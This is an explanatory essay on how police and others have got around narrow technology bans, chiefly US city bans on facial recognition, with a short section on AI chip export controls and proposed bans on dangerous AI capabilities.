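# How narrow technology bans are circumvented, and what this means for banning dangerous AI capabilities

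## What narrow technology bans are and which ones have been tested

A narrow technology ban is a law or rule that bars a defined group of people or organizations from one specific technology, or from one use of it, and leaves everything else legal. Legislators tend to choose narrow bans when a technology has many uncontroversial uses and a few that they consider too dangerous or too invasive. Two American examples have been in force long enough to show how people get around them. Since 2019, about twenty cities and counties have forbidden their police to use facial recognition, software that compares a photo of an unknown person with a database of known faces and returns likely matches. Since October 2022, the federal government has required a licence for exports of advanced AI chips to China. Similar rules against specific AI capabilities, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon,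 are now under discussion, and the two older cases offer some evidence of how well such rules would work.

### The four parts of a ban

A narrow ban has to specify whom it binds, what object or act it forbids, how it defines that object or act, and who enforces it. Each of these choices can leave a gap. Suppose a town council bars town departments from operating licence plate readers, which log passing cars. The ordinance defines a reader as a fixed camera that reads number plates automatically, and it makes the town clerk responsible for compliance. The county sheriff also patrols the town but isn't part of a town department, so the sheriff can install readers wherever the county pays for them. The town police can't operate a reader, but they can ask the shopping centre for the log from its own. They can also mount a reader on a patrol car, because it is then not a fixed camera. And if the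 police break the ban by hanging a fixed reader from a lamp post, the clerk has no staff to look for it and residents have no right to sue.

Real laws fill in the four parts very differently. San Francisco's ordinance, the first of the city bans, binds city departments but not businesses or private individuals. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Administrative Code* (2019) exempts federally regulated facilities at the airport and the port, as well as the District Attorney and the Sheriff when they certify in writing that an investigation or prosecution needs a particular technology. In September 2020, Portland, Oregon, passed a ban that also covers restaurants and other places open to the public. The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* (2021) calls it the most comprehensive to that date. Syracuse, New York, voted in May 2026 to ban biometric surveillance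 in most businesses, but financial institutions are exempt, according to the local news site Central Current.

San Francisco made it unlawful for a department to "obtain, retain, access, or use" the technology or any information obtained from it. The part about information is an obtained-information clause, which covers the results of a banned technology no matter who operated it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that compared 17 local bans in 2022, considers such a clause essential because staff who may not run a search could otherwise ask someone else to run it. Many smaller police departments already work that way, sending their photographs to state agencies, the FBI or fusion centres (regional offices where federal, state and local police pool intelligence).

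Definitions can fail by being too broad as well as too narrow. San Francisco's first one covered "an automated or semi-automated process that assists in identifying or verifying an individual" by their face. The Belfer Center's *Everything Local Surveillance Laws Are Missing In One Post* recounts that this included city employees' iPhones, which unlock by face, so the city had to amend the law. The current San Francisco Administrative Code lets departments keep a device with built-in face recognition if they cannot delete the feature and do not use it. It also limits the ban to "City-issued" software and devices, and the clause on obtained information now has the same limit. On a literal reading, that clause no longer covers a match that another agency produced on its own software. The drafters may not have meant this, since the code still has a separate exception for results the city receives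 without asking, which would then be mostly unnecessary. The police took the stricter view in January 2021, when a spokesman told The Markup that the department could not use any identification from facial recognition software.

The last part is enforcement. EFF wants members of the public to be able to enforce a ban by suing when someone breaks it, which is called a private right of action. Oakland gives that right to anyone, even if the police never searched for their face, which matters because people seldom learn of a search. In Syracuse, a business that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to $1,000 per instance, but only if someone takes it to court, according to local radio station WAER (2026). Minneapolis keeps evidence from a forbidden search out of court, and in Brookline, Massachusetts, an employee who runs such a search faces discipline.

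### Avoidance, exceptions and violations

Some ways of getting around a ban are legal. Lawful avoidance means doing something the ban does not cover, as when the town police move their plate reader from a lamp post to the roof of a patrol car. Use of a written exception means doing something the ban would forbid if its text did not specifically allow it. If the council had allowed fixed readers in searches for missing children, a police department that kept its readers running all year for that stated purpose would be using an exception, perhaps abusively. A plain violation means doing something that the ban forbids and no exception allows, such as keeping the reader on the lamp post.

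Avoidance, exceptions and violations require different repairs to a ban. To stop avoidance, the council has to rewrite the rule. Closing an exception means reopening a political bargain, since exceptions usually exist because somebody asked for them. When people violate a ban, its wording may be fine, and the problem is detecting and penalizing violations.

Avoidance often starts early. While San Francisco's ordinance was still awaiting the mayor's signature, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out to vendors, in *San Francisco Bans Facial Recognition Technology Amidst Wave of Government Scrutiny*, that they could still sell to private customers and sell other surveillance products. Pittsburgh's 2020 ban exempts databases and programs that another government body operates, so a Pittsburgh officer can legally accept a match from another police force. Ricky Burgess, a council member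 who voted for the ban under protest, told the meeting, "This does not stop facial recognition." San Francisco's 2019 text exempted only results that a department had not requested and that it logged in its annual report, so an officer there who asked for a search would have broken it. The Washington Post found in 2024 that police in both Austin and San Francisco had asked neighbouring forces for searches.

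It is sometimes unclear whether police have lawfully avoided a ban or violated it. The Markup examined 17 bans and found six cities where officials said police could still get facial recognition results. In one of them, Northampton, Massachusetts, police chief Jody Kasper thought the department could use information from outside agencies and businesses. Chad Marlow, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), thought this would violate the ordinance because it forbids spending any resources on facial recognition, including staff time, and makes no exceptions.

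### How a facial recognition search works

The New York City Police Department is not banned from using facial recognition and has used it since 2011. Under its policy, the NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026), an investigator starts with a probe image, which is a picture of an unknown face, often a still from a security camera. The investigator sends it with a case number to a unit of trained staff, who check that the request has a permitted purpose and choose the most usable picture. They may crop, rotate or brighten the picture, but they may not alter the facial features.

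Facial recognition software converts the face in an image, called the probe, into a set of numbers and compares them with the numbers for each photograph in a database. New York's database holds arrest and parole photographs. The software returns the closest candidates, typically in order of similarity. An examiner then compares each candidate with the probe by eye, looking at ears, hairline, scars and tattoos. If one appears to match, other examiners review the choice, the investigator runs a background check, and a supervisor approves or rejects the match.

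The report that goes back to the investigator carries a notice that the match is not probable cause, the degree of suspicion that American law requires for an arrest or a warrant. The match is only a lead because the software finds faces that resemble the probe, and it can find some even when the person in the picture is not in the database. If a database holds a million faces and the software wrongly matches one stranger in every hundred thousand, a search turns up about ten innocent lookalikes, plus the right person if their photograph is there.

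The checks that follow a facial recognition match are also weaker than they look. The software picks a candidate who resembles the suspect, so a witness will tend to choose that face from a photo lineup of less similar ones. A detective comparing the two pictures can make the same mistake. *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance on facial recognition technology*, an ACLU article by Yu and Wessler from April 2026, attributes at least seven of the fourteen publicly known wrongful arrests to lineups of this kind. Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. A bank investigator had sent a picture of the suspect to a mailing list, someone on the list ran it through facial recognition, and the detectives added little beyond their own impression that the two faces looked alike.

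The NYPD's policy states that the department has never arrested anyone solely on a facial recognition result. Yu and Wessler's list nonetheless includes Trevis Williams, whom New York police arrested in April 2025 although he was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the suspect. Both can be true, because an arrest isn't based "solely" on the search if the police did anything else afterwards, however much the search influenced what they did.

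### The city bans since 2019

On 14 May 2019, San Francisco's supervisors voted 8 to 1 for the first ban, according to KQED's *San Francisco Bans Police, Municipal Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2019). The ordinance required city departments to get approval for surveillance equipment in general and barred them from having facial recognition at all. Mehrotra (2019), in *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*, traces it to a review of city policy that followed a 2009 incident involving a different technology. A licence plate reader mistook Denise Green's Lexus for a stolen car, and six officers forced her to her knees at gunpoint.

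Oakland and Somerville, Massachusetts, passed bans the same year, and Berkeley's council considered one in October. Before then, communities had usually debated a new surveillance tool and then adopted it with some promise of oversight. Catherine Crump, who directs a technology law clinic at UC Berkeley, told the ABA Journal that she had never before seen them put a moratorium on one. Most of the other bans, including those in Boston, Portland and Pittsburgh, came in 2020, the year of the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police* puts the total at roughly 18 cities by the end of that year. Five more municipalities passed bans in 2021, and none did in 2022 or 2023.

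Some of the reasons that cities and campaigners gave for banning facial recognition have held up better than others. San Francisco's ordinance asserts that the technology will "exacerbate racial injustice" and threaten "our ability to live free of continuous government monitoring". The first claim rests partly on several studies that found more false matches for people of colour and for women. That gap has narrowed. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reported in June 2026 that the top-ranked algorithms in the latest federal tests show very small differences between groups. Wrongful arrests are now the most familiar argument for bans, but they can have played little part at the start, because only one of Yu and Wessler's fourteen cases came before San Francisco's vote, the arrest of Nijeer Parks in New Jersey in February 2019.

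Better software strengthens the fear of mass surveillance, which does not depend on errors. Brian Hofer, who chaired Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission, told Mehrotra that his biggest concern was that the technology would "get too good and be the perfect form of surveillance". Critics of the ban accepted some of these worries but still opposed it. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, wanted safeguards on how police use the technology instead of a prohibition. If errors were the only reason for a ban, Castro's position would get stronger every year as the software improved, but it is a much weaker answer to Hofer's concern.

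The number of facial recognition bans in force depends on what counts as a ban. The Star's *US states push back against use of facial recognition by police* (2021) counted nearly two dozen cities and at least seven states, but included laws that only limited government use. In May 2024, the Washington Post reported bans in 21 cities or counties and the state of Vermont, using figures from the Security Industry Association, a trade group. The most recent count, by Yu and Wessler in April 2026, is "more than 20 cities and other jurisdictions", without a list. The number has therefore probably changed little in two years. It can also fall. Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (2022) reported that Virginia was about to drop its state ban only a year after approving it.

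### Chip controls and bans on AI capabilities

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued rules requiring a licence to send China the most powerful AI chips (defined by performance limits), computers that contain them, or machinery for making advanced chips. The Bureau announced that it would generally refuse these licences. The rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Their stated purpose was to keep China from using this computing power to modernise its military, develop weapons of mass destruction and surveil its own population. These chip controls restrain companies and foreign buyers, many of whom stand to make money by getting round them, whereas a city ban restrains the government that passed it, including the police who would normally investigate a breach.

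A ban on an AI capability would forbid people to build, release or use an AI system that can do a specified dangerous thing. The EU AI Act already prohibits certain uses of AI, but proposals aimed at what a system can do are newer. In February 2025 the British government announced a criminal offence of possessing, creating or distributing AI tools designed to generate images of child sexual abuse. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, calls for a ban on developing AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. In 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which covered developers of models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. The bill would have forbidden them to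 release a model that carried an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, and the state's attorney general would have enforced it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because smaller, specialised models outside the definition might be just as dangerous.

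## Asking another agency to run the search

The best-documented way for police to get around a facial recognition ban is to ask another agency to run the photograph through its software and share the result. A city council can bind only its own departments. The police in the next town, the state police and the FBI may still have the software, and they regularly exchange information about suspects with the city's officers.

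Suppose a detective in a city that bans facial recognition has a still from a shop's security camera but doesn't know who is in it. The detective emails the still to an officer in a neighbouring department or an analyst at a fusion centre. That person runs it through facial recognition software, looks through the candidates, and emails back the most likely photographs, sometimes with a name or a link to the website they came from. The detective then treats the reply like any other tip and looks for evidence to support it. Often the only written record is the emails and any log kept by the other agency's software. MacMillan (2024), investigating for the Washington Post, found that investigators rarely mention facial recognition in police reports, even where it is legal.

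A search by another agency can also skip the checks that a department with its own system would make, such as New York's reviews by other examiners and a supervisor. A detective who emails an acquaintance in another town gets whichever result the acquaintance thinks looks right. If police circumvent a ban this way, their city may have fewer searches, but those searches may be done less carefully.

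The photograph can reach the other agency in three ways. A detective can ask for a facial recognition search. A department can circulate a bulletin asking whether anyone recognises a suspect, and an agency that receives it can decide to run the search. Or the department can have standing access to a system that a state or regional body owns. The difference matters because some ordinances forbid police to ask for a search but let them use results they did not request.

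### Explicit requests in Austin and San Francisco

Austin's council banned facial recognition in June 2020. Austin police then discovered that police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles to the north, had Clearview AI, a program that searches billions of images collected from social media and other websites. Emails and other documents that MacMillan obtained show that Austin police received the results of at least 13 searches from Leander. In at least six cases, between May 2022 and January 2024, an Austin officer had explicitly asked for the search. It is unclear whether anybody asked for the other seven.

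Most of the searches went through one Leander officer, David Wilson, whose name spread among Austin's police by word of mouth. "I was referred to you by our Robbery Unit," a detective wrote to him in December 2022. Clearview forbids police customers to share their access with anyone outside their agency, and in 2023 it told them it would start restricting the export of results. This made little difference in Leander, where Wilson could still paste the pictures into an email and appears to have done so several times after the announcement.

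Some of the results were useful to the police. "That's him! Thank you very much," an Austin officer replied to one set of photographs, and the man in them was later charged with aggravated assault. Another search pointed to Tyrell Johnson as a suspect in an armed robbery. Johnson says he is innocent, while prosecutors say he has the same hand tattoo as the robber and wore the same clothes in a video on social media. A spokeswoman for the Austin police told MacMillan that neither the department nor city officials had authorised these searches, and that the department would review them for violations.

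San Francisco's police have admitted to fewer requests, none of which produced a match. The fullest account is a letter to the city's supervisors (San Francisco Police Department, 2023), which describes requests by two officers. On 20 May 2020, one officer sent photographs from a robbery to a fusion centre analyst and asked for a facial recognition search. Eight days later, the same officer sent a fusion centre photographs from another robbery and from an assault on an elderly man. In June 2021, a different officer sent footage from a stabbing to a fusion centre and, six days later, to the police in neighbouring Daly City. A San Francisco officer eventually recognised the stabbing suspect after the department had sent out three ordinary alerts.

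The department admitted to four or five of these requests, depending on whether the photographs of 28 May 2020 count as one request or two. Its letter gives four. MacMillan gives five, presumably because those photographs came from two separate crimes. Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use* reports that the police admitted to six, but nothing in the letter supports that.

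The true total may be higher. In July 2024, Brian Hofer's watchdog group, Secure Justice, sued the city. KALW's *A recent lawsuit claims SFPD is violating facial recognition bans* (2024) reports that the group's evidence includes emails from officers. According to a San Francisco Standard story excerpted in IBIA's *Speed Read* (2024), a biometrics trade association's news digest, the group alleges at least seven more requests by at least six other officers, some of whom titled their emails "Facial Recognition". (This may be where the figure of six violations came from.) If Secure Justice is right, at least eight officers made at least eleven requests in total. 48 Hills' *What happened to SF's privacy culture?* (2026) reports that Hofer said in July 2026 the group was still litigating, so these remain allegations.

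Ignorance of the law could explain some of San Francisco's requests. The ban took effect in July 2019, but the department held no training on it until September 2020, after all the requests it has admitted making that year. But on 28 January 2021, it sent every member a bulletin confirming that they could not lawfully obtain facial recognition information "from city or non-city entities", with very narrow exceptions. The requests about the stabbing came five months later. Evan Sernoffsky, a police spokesman, conceded to MacMillan that the requests had violated the ordinance and said the department had not authorised them. The city imposed no consequences on the department.

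### Bulletins that another agency answers

In 2020, San Francisco's police were looking for someone who had illegally fired a gun, and they circulated a bulletin with a picture from a surveillance camera. The Northern California Regional Intelligence Center (NCRIC), the Bay Area's fusion centre, ran the picture through its facial recognition software and sent back a match. The police said that they had not asked for it and that several officers had already recognised the suspect on their own. Chesa Boudin, the district attorney at the time, still would not use the match. "We cannot rely on evidence gathered in violation of that law," he said, in a statement quoted in Techdirt's *California Intelligence Center's Facial Recognition Searches Are Turning Good Evidence Into Illegally-Obtained* (2020).

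Whether the police broke the ban depends on what counts as a request. San Francisco's 2019 ordinance excused a department only for results it had not requested. The bulletin asked other agencies to help find a man and did not mention facial recognition. But NCRIC's director, Mike Sena, told The Markup that the centre runs a facial recognition search anytime it gets an identification request. An officer who knows this can get a search by sending a bulletin like this one.

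Boudin later told MacMillan that he had seen evidence of police commonly doing this with "be on the lookout" fliers, and that the fliers gave them plausible deniability. Sernoffsky called the claim an "outlandish conspiracy theory" and said it was absolutely false that the department routinely did so. The gun case is the only example in MacMillan's article, so the article offers little evidence that the practice was common. But the fliers could have led to face searches even if police didn't intend them to. If Sena's account is accurate, NCRIC searched for the face in every San Francisco bulletin it received.

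The department was also well placed to know how NCRIC worked. EFF told the city's public records appeals body that two San Francisco officers were assigned to the centre and that the police chief, William Scott, chaired its executive board. The department replied that it could find no agreement governing the partnership and no emails discussing facial recognition from the first year and a half of the ban. The claim about emails seems inconsistent with its later letter to the supervisors, which describes requests to a fusion centre in May 2020. The appeals body ruled that the department had violated state and local records laws.

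Techdirt's article suggests a simple fix: NCRIC could flag bulletins from cities with bans and leave those faces out of its searches, and the police could discard any results they still received. San Francisco was well placed to ask for this because its own chief chaired the board. Sena objects that an analyst who has identified a possible murderer can't be expected to keep quiet about it. "We are not going to just sit on it," he told MacMillan. But his argument is strongest once a match exists, and a flag would prevent the search.

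### A fire marshal's search in New York

New York's police may use facial recognition, but their own policy limits searches to arrest and parole photographs unless senior officials approve a wider search in a specific case. In 2024, detectives got around that limit with the fire department's help. The case is unusually well documented because a judge published the emails.

In April 2024, a man allegedly threw an object at a student during a pro-Palestinian protest at Columbia University. The police department's own software failed to identify him, so the police posted his picture on a public Instagram account. On 3 June, a fire marshal emailed a detective that he had run the post "through our facial" and found a man who had graduated from Ossining High School in 2022. The fire department had used Clearview's facial recognition software since December 2022 and paid for it with federal Homeland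 Security grants, according to Amsterdam News.

The detective watched a video of the graduation. About two hours after the marshal's first email, the detective had a name, a date of birth and a driver's licence number. The marshal then pulled the licence photograph, which the police could not have obtained without a warrant or subpoena. Somebody in the police department altered the length of the neck in the photograph, and the police put the altered version in a photo lineup. The complainant picked it out, and the police arrested Zuhdi Ahmed.

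Judge Valentina Morales, in *The People of the State of New York v. Zuhdi A* (2025), found that these steps "clearly contravene official NYPD policy". That policy is the department's own rule, not a city ban. She also found that the marshal had acted as a law enforcement officer, since New York gives fire marshals police powers, and that prosecutors were therefore responsible for disclosing his records. Prosecutors had learned of the fire department's role only about four months after Ahmed's first court appearance, when his lawyer prompted them to question the detective.

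Morales dismissed the case because the prosecution had used 187 days against a limit of 183, largely by failing to disclose evidence. She did not rule that an improper search makes a prosecution invalid, so the decision gives the police no direct reason to stop, though prosecutors now have a reason to ask detectives early on how they got a suspect's name.

Morales read the emails but could not tell whether the police had asked for the search. The prosecution gave two accounts, both saying that the marshal acted on his own initiative, after seeing a wanted flier in one and an internal police alert in the other. But his first email followed a phone call, and nobody established who had made it. He later told the detective not to "hesitate to reach out again", which suggested to Morales that the police might have asked him the first time. Amsterdam News reports as fact that the police asked for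 the search.

The Legal Aid Society (2025), which represented Ahmed, asked the inspector general who oversees the city's police to investigate. Its complaint describes a second case, in which the police department's facial recognition section reported no match and a detective uploaded one a few hours later. That match came from a unit in the department's Intelligence Division, and the Legal Aid Society wants to know which photographs the unit searched. The organization has also sued to obtain the fire department's facial recognition records (*LAS Sues FDNY Over Failure to Release Facial Recognition Records*).

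The NYPD has since tightened its policy, at least on paper. The version that Morales quoted let either of two senior officials approve a search outside the arrest and parole photographs. The February 2026 revision lists three officials joined by "and", so a detective now seems to need approval from all three.

### Shared systems and written exemptions

Some city bans let police use other governments' systems, so officers don't need a helpful acquaintance. Pittsburgh's ban exempts technology "regulated, operated, maintained, and published by another government entity". Before the vote, council member Ricky Burgess told his colleagues that the city was already using facial recognition through the state of Pennsylvania and that "we have no control over it whatsoever". A police spokesperson told MacMillan that the department does not use the technology. That could be true of the department's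 own software even if its officers receive results from the state's.

The Markup found similar language in the Boston, Madison and Alameda bans. Officials were open about these exemptions. When Alameda passed its ban, an assistant city manager testified that the city could use the FBI's software during a crime spree, although it would not pay for the technology or be "directly seeking" it. In Boston, an aide to the councillor who wrote the ban confirmed that police might have access through other agencies. Easthampton's police said they could use a match as evidence if it came from another law enforcement agency, but not from a business.

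Northampton is the only one of The Markup's six cities whose ordinance has no such exemption. Chad Marlow disputes the police chief's reading of it, arguing that staff may not spend working time on facial recognition. That argument would apply to any officer who emails a photograph to a fusion centre or reads the reply. If Marlow is right, a city could stop outside searches without mentioning results in its ordinance. But the chief runs the department, and Marlow's reading has little effect unless a court or the city imposes it.

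Five of the 17 bans that EFF compared had an exemption for results obtained by others. The Markup counted six cities where officials described a loophole, so its count can include a place like Northampton, where the loophole may exist only in how the police interpret the ban.

A San Francisco police officer could look within the city's own government, rather than in Daly City, for someone to run a facial recognition search. *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (2025), a report by the San Francisco Controller's Office, lists facial recognition software among the tools of both the Sheriff and the District Attorney, who are largely exempt from the surveillance ordinance. None of the requests that the police have admitted to went to either office.

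### Clauses on requests and results

The usual remedy is to ban both requesting a search and using its results. Berkeley's ordinance makes it a violation for city staff to "obtain, retain, request, access, or use" facial recognition or any information obtained from it. A ban on requests also covers searches that find nothing. Every search that San Francisco's police have admitted requesting returned no results, so under an ordinance that banned only the use of results, the officers could have argued that they had done nothing wrong.

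Berkeley also has rules for search results that staff receive by accident. The council's text excuses them only if they did not solicit the result, do not use it for any purpose and promptly destroy all copies (City of Berkeley, 2019). They must also log the incident for the city's annual technology report, and EFF thinks this reporting could reveal a pattern of incidents that were not really accidental.

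Another subsection of Berkeley's municipal code exempts evidence about a specific crime that may have come from facial recognition but "was not intentionally solicited". Read alone, this would let Berkeley's police use a match like the one NCRIC sent to San Francisco. The stricter subsection applies "notwithstanding any other provision" of the chapter, which normally means that it prevails in a conflict, but a police lawyer could still argue that the exemption applies.

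Boston forbids its police from asking another agency to run a search, which EFF regards as the minimum. Such a rule covers Austin's explicit email requests to Leander but not a bulletin that another agency decides to answer, and the New York case shows how hard it can be to tell the two apart afterwards. The New Orleans ordinance that EFF examined went further and barred the use of information that somebody had generated with facial recognition "with the knowledge of" a city official. That might cover an officer who sends a bulletin to NCRIC knowing what its analysts will do with it, but only if someone can prove what the officer knew.

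Austin is the hardest test of this remedy because its ban already had a clause on obtained information when its officers began writing to Leander. Austin City Council's *Resolution No. 20200611-095* (2020) declares that the city shall use neither facial recognition "nor information obtained from" it for criminal investigations. If the city receives such information inadvertently, or the police decide that an imminent threat makes it necessary, the City Manager has to approve and the council and the public must get a prompt report. The resolution covers all 13 results, including the seven that Austin's officers may not have asked for. The police spokeswoman said that nobody had authorised the searches, which implies that nobody followed the approval procedure either.

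The gap in Austin was in enforcement, not in the wording about results. The resolution is a statement of city policy that also covers tear gas, chokeholds and no-knock warrants, and it leaves the City Manager to bring police rules into line. It sets no penalty for using facial recognition and gives residents no right to sue. The officers could expect that nobody outside the two departments would read their emails, and it seems nobody did for almost two years.

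An obtained-information clause still has some effect. In Austin the police had to disown the searches and promise a review, whereas a Pittsburgh detective could have sent the same emails legally and nobody would have had to explain them. In San Francisco, the district attorney refused to rely on a match. The clause may also have deterred some officers from asking, but there is no way to tell how many, because the 13 results come from a single neighbouring department and nobody knows how often Austin's detectives would have used facial recognition without a ban.

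Even under a well-enforced clause, a detective who deletes an email naming a suspect will still remember the name, and may then find other evidence that seems to lead to the same person. San Francisco's police said officers had recognised the gun suspect before the match arrived. That may well be true, but any department with such a clause has an incentive to say so. The police may also not know where a tip came from. Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts told The Markup that it can be difficult for police to make sure facial recognition played no part in a tip.

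Crockford prefers a federal restriction, which would also bind the agencies that now run searches for others. Without one, a city could at least look for evidence in those agencies' records. The NYPD, for example, runs searches for outside agencies and documents each request. Auditors in a city with a ban could ask its neighbours and the local fusion centre for such records every year, rather than rely on newspapers to request them.

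Austin later passed a broader surveillance law, the TRUST Act, on 23 April 2026, according to Strategic Partnerships' *Austin adopts TRUST Act as Texas cities split on license plate readers* (2026). A City Cast Austin guide says the law does not allow tools that use facial recognition. The February draft, Austin City Council's *Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) Act* (2026), barred only facial recognition "inconsistent with City policy", so its limits depended on the 2020 resolution. It also required council approval before a department makes an agreement with an outside body to use surveillance technology or the information it provides. A detective's email to an officer in Leander would probably not count as such an agreement. The draft called for an annual report on violations, but only for technologies that the council had approved, so a forbidden facial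 recognition search would not have to appear in it.

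## Getting results from private operators and vendors

Most city bans on facial recognition bind the police but leave shops, landlords, charities and software companies free to use it. If one of them uses it to identify a suspect, the police can get the name without owning the software or asking another police force.

Police can get the results in several ways. If a shop's cameras recognise a known thief, a guard can phone in a tip. A camera network can automatically alert officers whenever a wanted person walks past. A detective can email a photograph to the operator's staff and ask them to find the person. Detectives can also use a vendor's software on a free trial, or the vendor can offer licences in return for police data instead of money.

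A rule against all of this is hard to write, because a city wants its residents to report what they see, and an officer who takes a call may not know whether the caller or a computer recognised the face. But private operators don't have the same duties as the police. Danny Engelberg, the chief public defender in New Orleans, pointed out in The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) that a private group need not share information about its matches, even when that information could be critical in court.

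### The official route in New Orleans

New Orleans banned facial recognition in December 2020, a month after local reporters revealed that city police had been using it through the FBI and the state police. The ban covered both the technology and information derived from it. It made an exception for evidence that others had produced without the city's request or knowledge, according to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing and other surveillance* (2020).

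In July 2022, during a surge in murders, the New Orleans council partly reversed its ban on police use of facial recognition. Its new ordinance lists 39 crimes for which the police may request a facial recognition search (Insurance Journal, 2022). Myers reports in *New Orleans reinstates police use of facial recognition, reversing earlier ban* that the police still could not run the searches themselves.

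The procedure for requesting a facial recognition search is slow. The New Orleans Police Department's *Use of Facial Recognition for Criminal Investigations* (2022) requires a detective to certify that all other reasonable ways of identifying the person have failed. A supervisor and the department's intelligence unit then review the request. If they approve it, a state fusion center in Baton Rouge runs the picture and returns a match only if at least two examiners agree. The policy also forbids using facial recognition "as a surveillance tool".

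Detectives got little out of this. ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs* reports that a federal audit found only 19 requests in 2023, one of which produced a match that helped investigators. Several investigators told the auditors they were reluctant to ask again because of delays and the low chance of a match. A faster alternative was already running in the French Quarter.

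### Project NOLA's live alerts

Bryan Lagarde, a former New Orleans police officer, founded the nonprofit Project NOLA in 2009. It has access to about 5,000 cameras, mostly on the property of businesses and residents who agree to host them. It has no contract with the city and gets no money from it. According to the Washington Post, Lagarde began adding cameras with facial recognition in early 2023, after a local woman left the group $87,000. NPR's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025) gives the year as 2022. More than 200 cameras eventually had facial recognition.

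Project NOLA's system starts with a list of people to find and compares everyone who passes its cameras with that list, whereas an ordinary facial recognition search starts with a picture of an unknown person. Lagarde built the database partly from police booking photographs, and in 2023 the group said it contained more than 30,000 "local suspected and known criminals". When a camera matched someone on the list of wanted suspects, an app sent the person's name and location to officers who had installed it on their phones. The officers looked the person up, went to the location and tried to make an arrest.

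Project NOLA's Facebook posts credit its facial recognition cameras with a role in at least 34 arrests. Police records show that the official route helped in only one case that led to an arrest over roughly the same period. Project NOLA's figure is hard to check because the city did not count such arrests and Lagarde posts only a small fraction of his matches. Police sergeant David Barnes told the Washington Post that Lagarde sometimes overstates his technology's contribution. But even if half of the claims are wrong, the unofficial route contributed to far more arrests than the official one. It was also used in cases that the council had probably not meant to include, since prosecutors charged at least four of the people arrested only with nonviolent crimes.

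Private ownership may have got around another restriction. Since 2020, federal law has barred agencies from spending federal funds on equipment from Dahua, a Chinese camera maker. Several of Project NOLA's cameras look nearly identical to Dahua's, and officers used a Dahua app to view the footage. Lagarde would not name the manufacturer. The police department receives tens of millions of federal dollars, so it would have had trouble buying Dahua cameras itself, but officers could view Project NOLA's footage without the department buying any cameras.

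### Whether the alerts were only tips

Some city officials argued that the police had not broken the ordinance, because they neither owned the cameras nor hired Lagarde and were only receiving tips. District attorney Jason Williams, who had worked on the 2020 ban as a council member, compared a call from Lagarde to one from a "Miss Johnson" who sees a crime from her window.

The comparison is reasonable for a phone call that the police did nothing to prompt, but less convincing for an alert on an app that an officer installed to receive alerts. The 2020 exception would not have covered these alerts either, since the officers knew how Project NOLA produced them.

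In some cases the police asked for help directly. In 2024, a detective investigating a stolen phone sent Lagarde stills from the city's own cameras. Lagarde used a tool that recognises clothing to find earlier footage of the suspect, which included better pictures of his face. He ran those through facial recognition and gave the detective a possible name. The detective found photographs on social media of a man whose looks and tattoos matched the suspect's, and got a warrant. Lagarde then put the man on the watch list. A few days later, the cameras detected him in the French Quarter and alerted the police, who arrested him.

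This case also weakens Lagarde's point that the police could not add anyone to the watch list. They couldn't do so directly, but a detective's request led Lagarde to add someone. The clothing tool raises a separate problem, because New Orleans had also banned software that tracks people by characteristics such as clothing (Veritone Track is a commercial example). The 2022 ordinance left that ban in place. Barnes answered that the detective had asked only for videos of the suspect, not for his location. The police report mentioned Lagarde's help in identifying the man but not the facial recognition or the live alerts.

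Lagarde's main defence is that he was open about his work from the start. He did post about successful matches on Facebook, and he has released emails in which he urged the police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, to review the department's facial recognition policy. He told Fox News that she had previously assured him the live alerts complied with the policy. He also considers his system more accountable than a government one, because the people who host the cameras can unplug them.

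His openness does not settle whether the police followed the law. The ordinance required the police department, not him, to report to the council, and the department's reports included none of the Project NOLA cases. Most of the detailed arrest records that the Washington Post obtained did not disclose the matches either. People walking past a camera also have no way to turn it off, while a bar owner can unplug it.

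The ACLU (2025) reads the 2022 ordinance as allowing searches in particular investigations while keeping the ban on facial recognition as a surveillance tool. Constantly scanning a street for anyone on a list would then be illegal no matter who owned the cameras. Agaro (2025), in *Project Dystopia*, an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, reaches the same conclusion and calls the police's use of the system a clear violation. This seems the better reading, because the council had specified which crimes justified a search and wanted a report on each one, and those limits would mean little if the police could avoid them by getting the results from a private operator. Kirkpatrick has been more cautious, saying only that the cooperation might violate the ordinance.

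### The pause and what continued

The Washington Post began requesting records about the alerts in February 2025. That spring a police captain flagged the alerts as a possible problem, and on 8 April Kirkpatrick told Project NOLA to turn them off until she was sure they were legal. The pause first covered the district that includes the French Quarter, then the whole city a few weeks later.

Her order stopped the automatic alerts to officers' phones, but the cameras kept scanning. The alerts still went to Project NOLA's staff, who gave officers the same information the app had sent, the locations of wanted people, by phone, text and email. Kirkpatrick continued to defend the technology, and in remarks reproduced in the AI Incident Database she described its use through Project NOLA as "well within our boundaries of the ordinance".

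It is unclear how firmly the department discouraged officers from using the network. According to Biometric Update's *New Orleans crime camera network limits police over video release policy*, Project NOLA said police requests for footage had fallen by nearly 80 percent since May, after supervisors allegedly warned officers that they could be disciplined. But Matthew Wollenweber, a privacy researcher who has obtained thousands of pages of police records, says the department never ordered officers to stop. Supervisors may have given the warnings only verbally, or Project NOLA may have exaggerated them.

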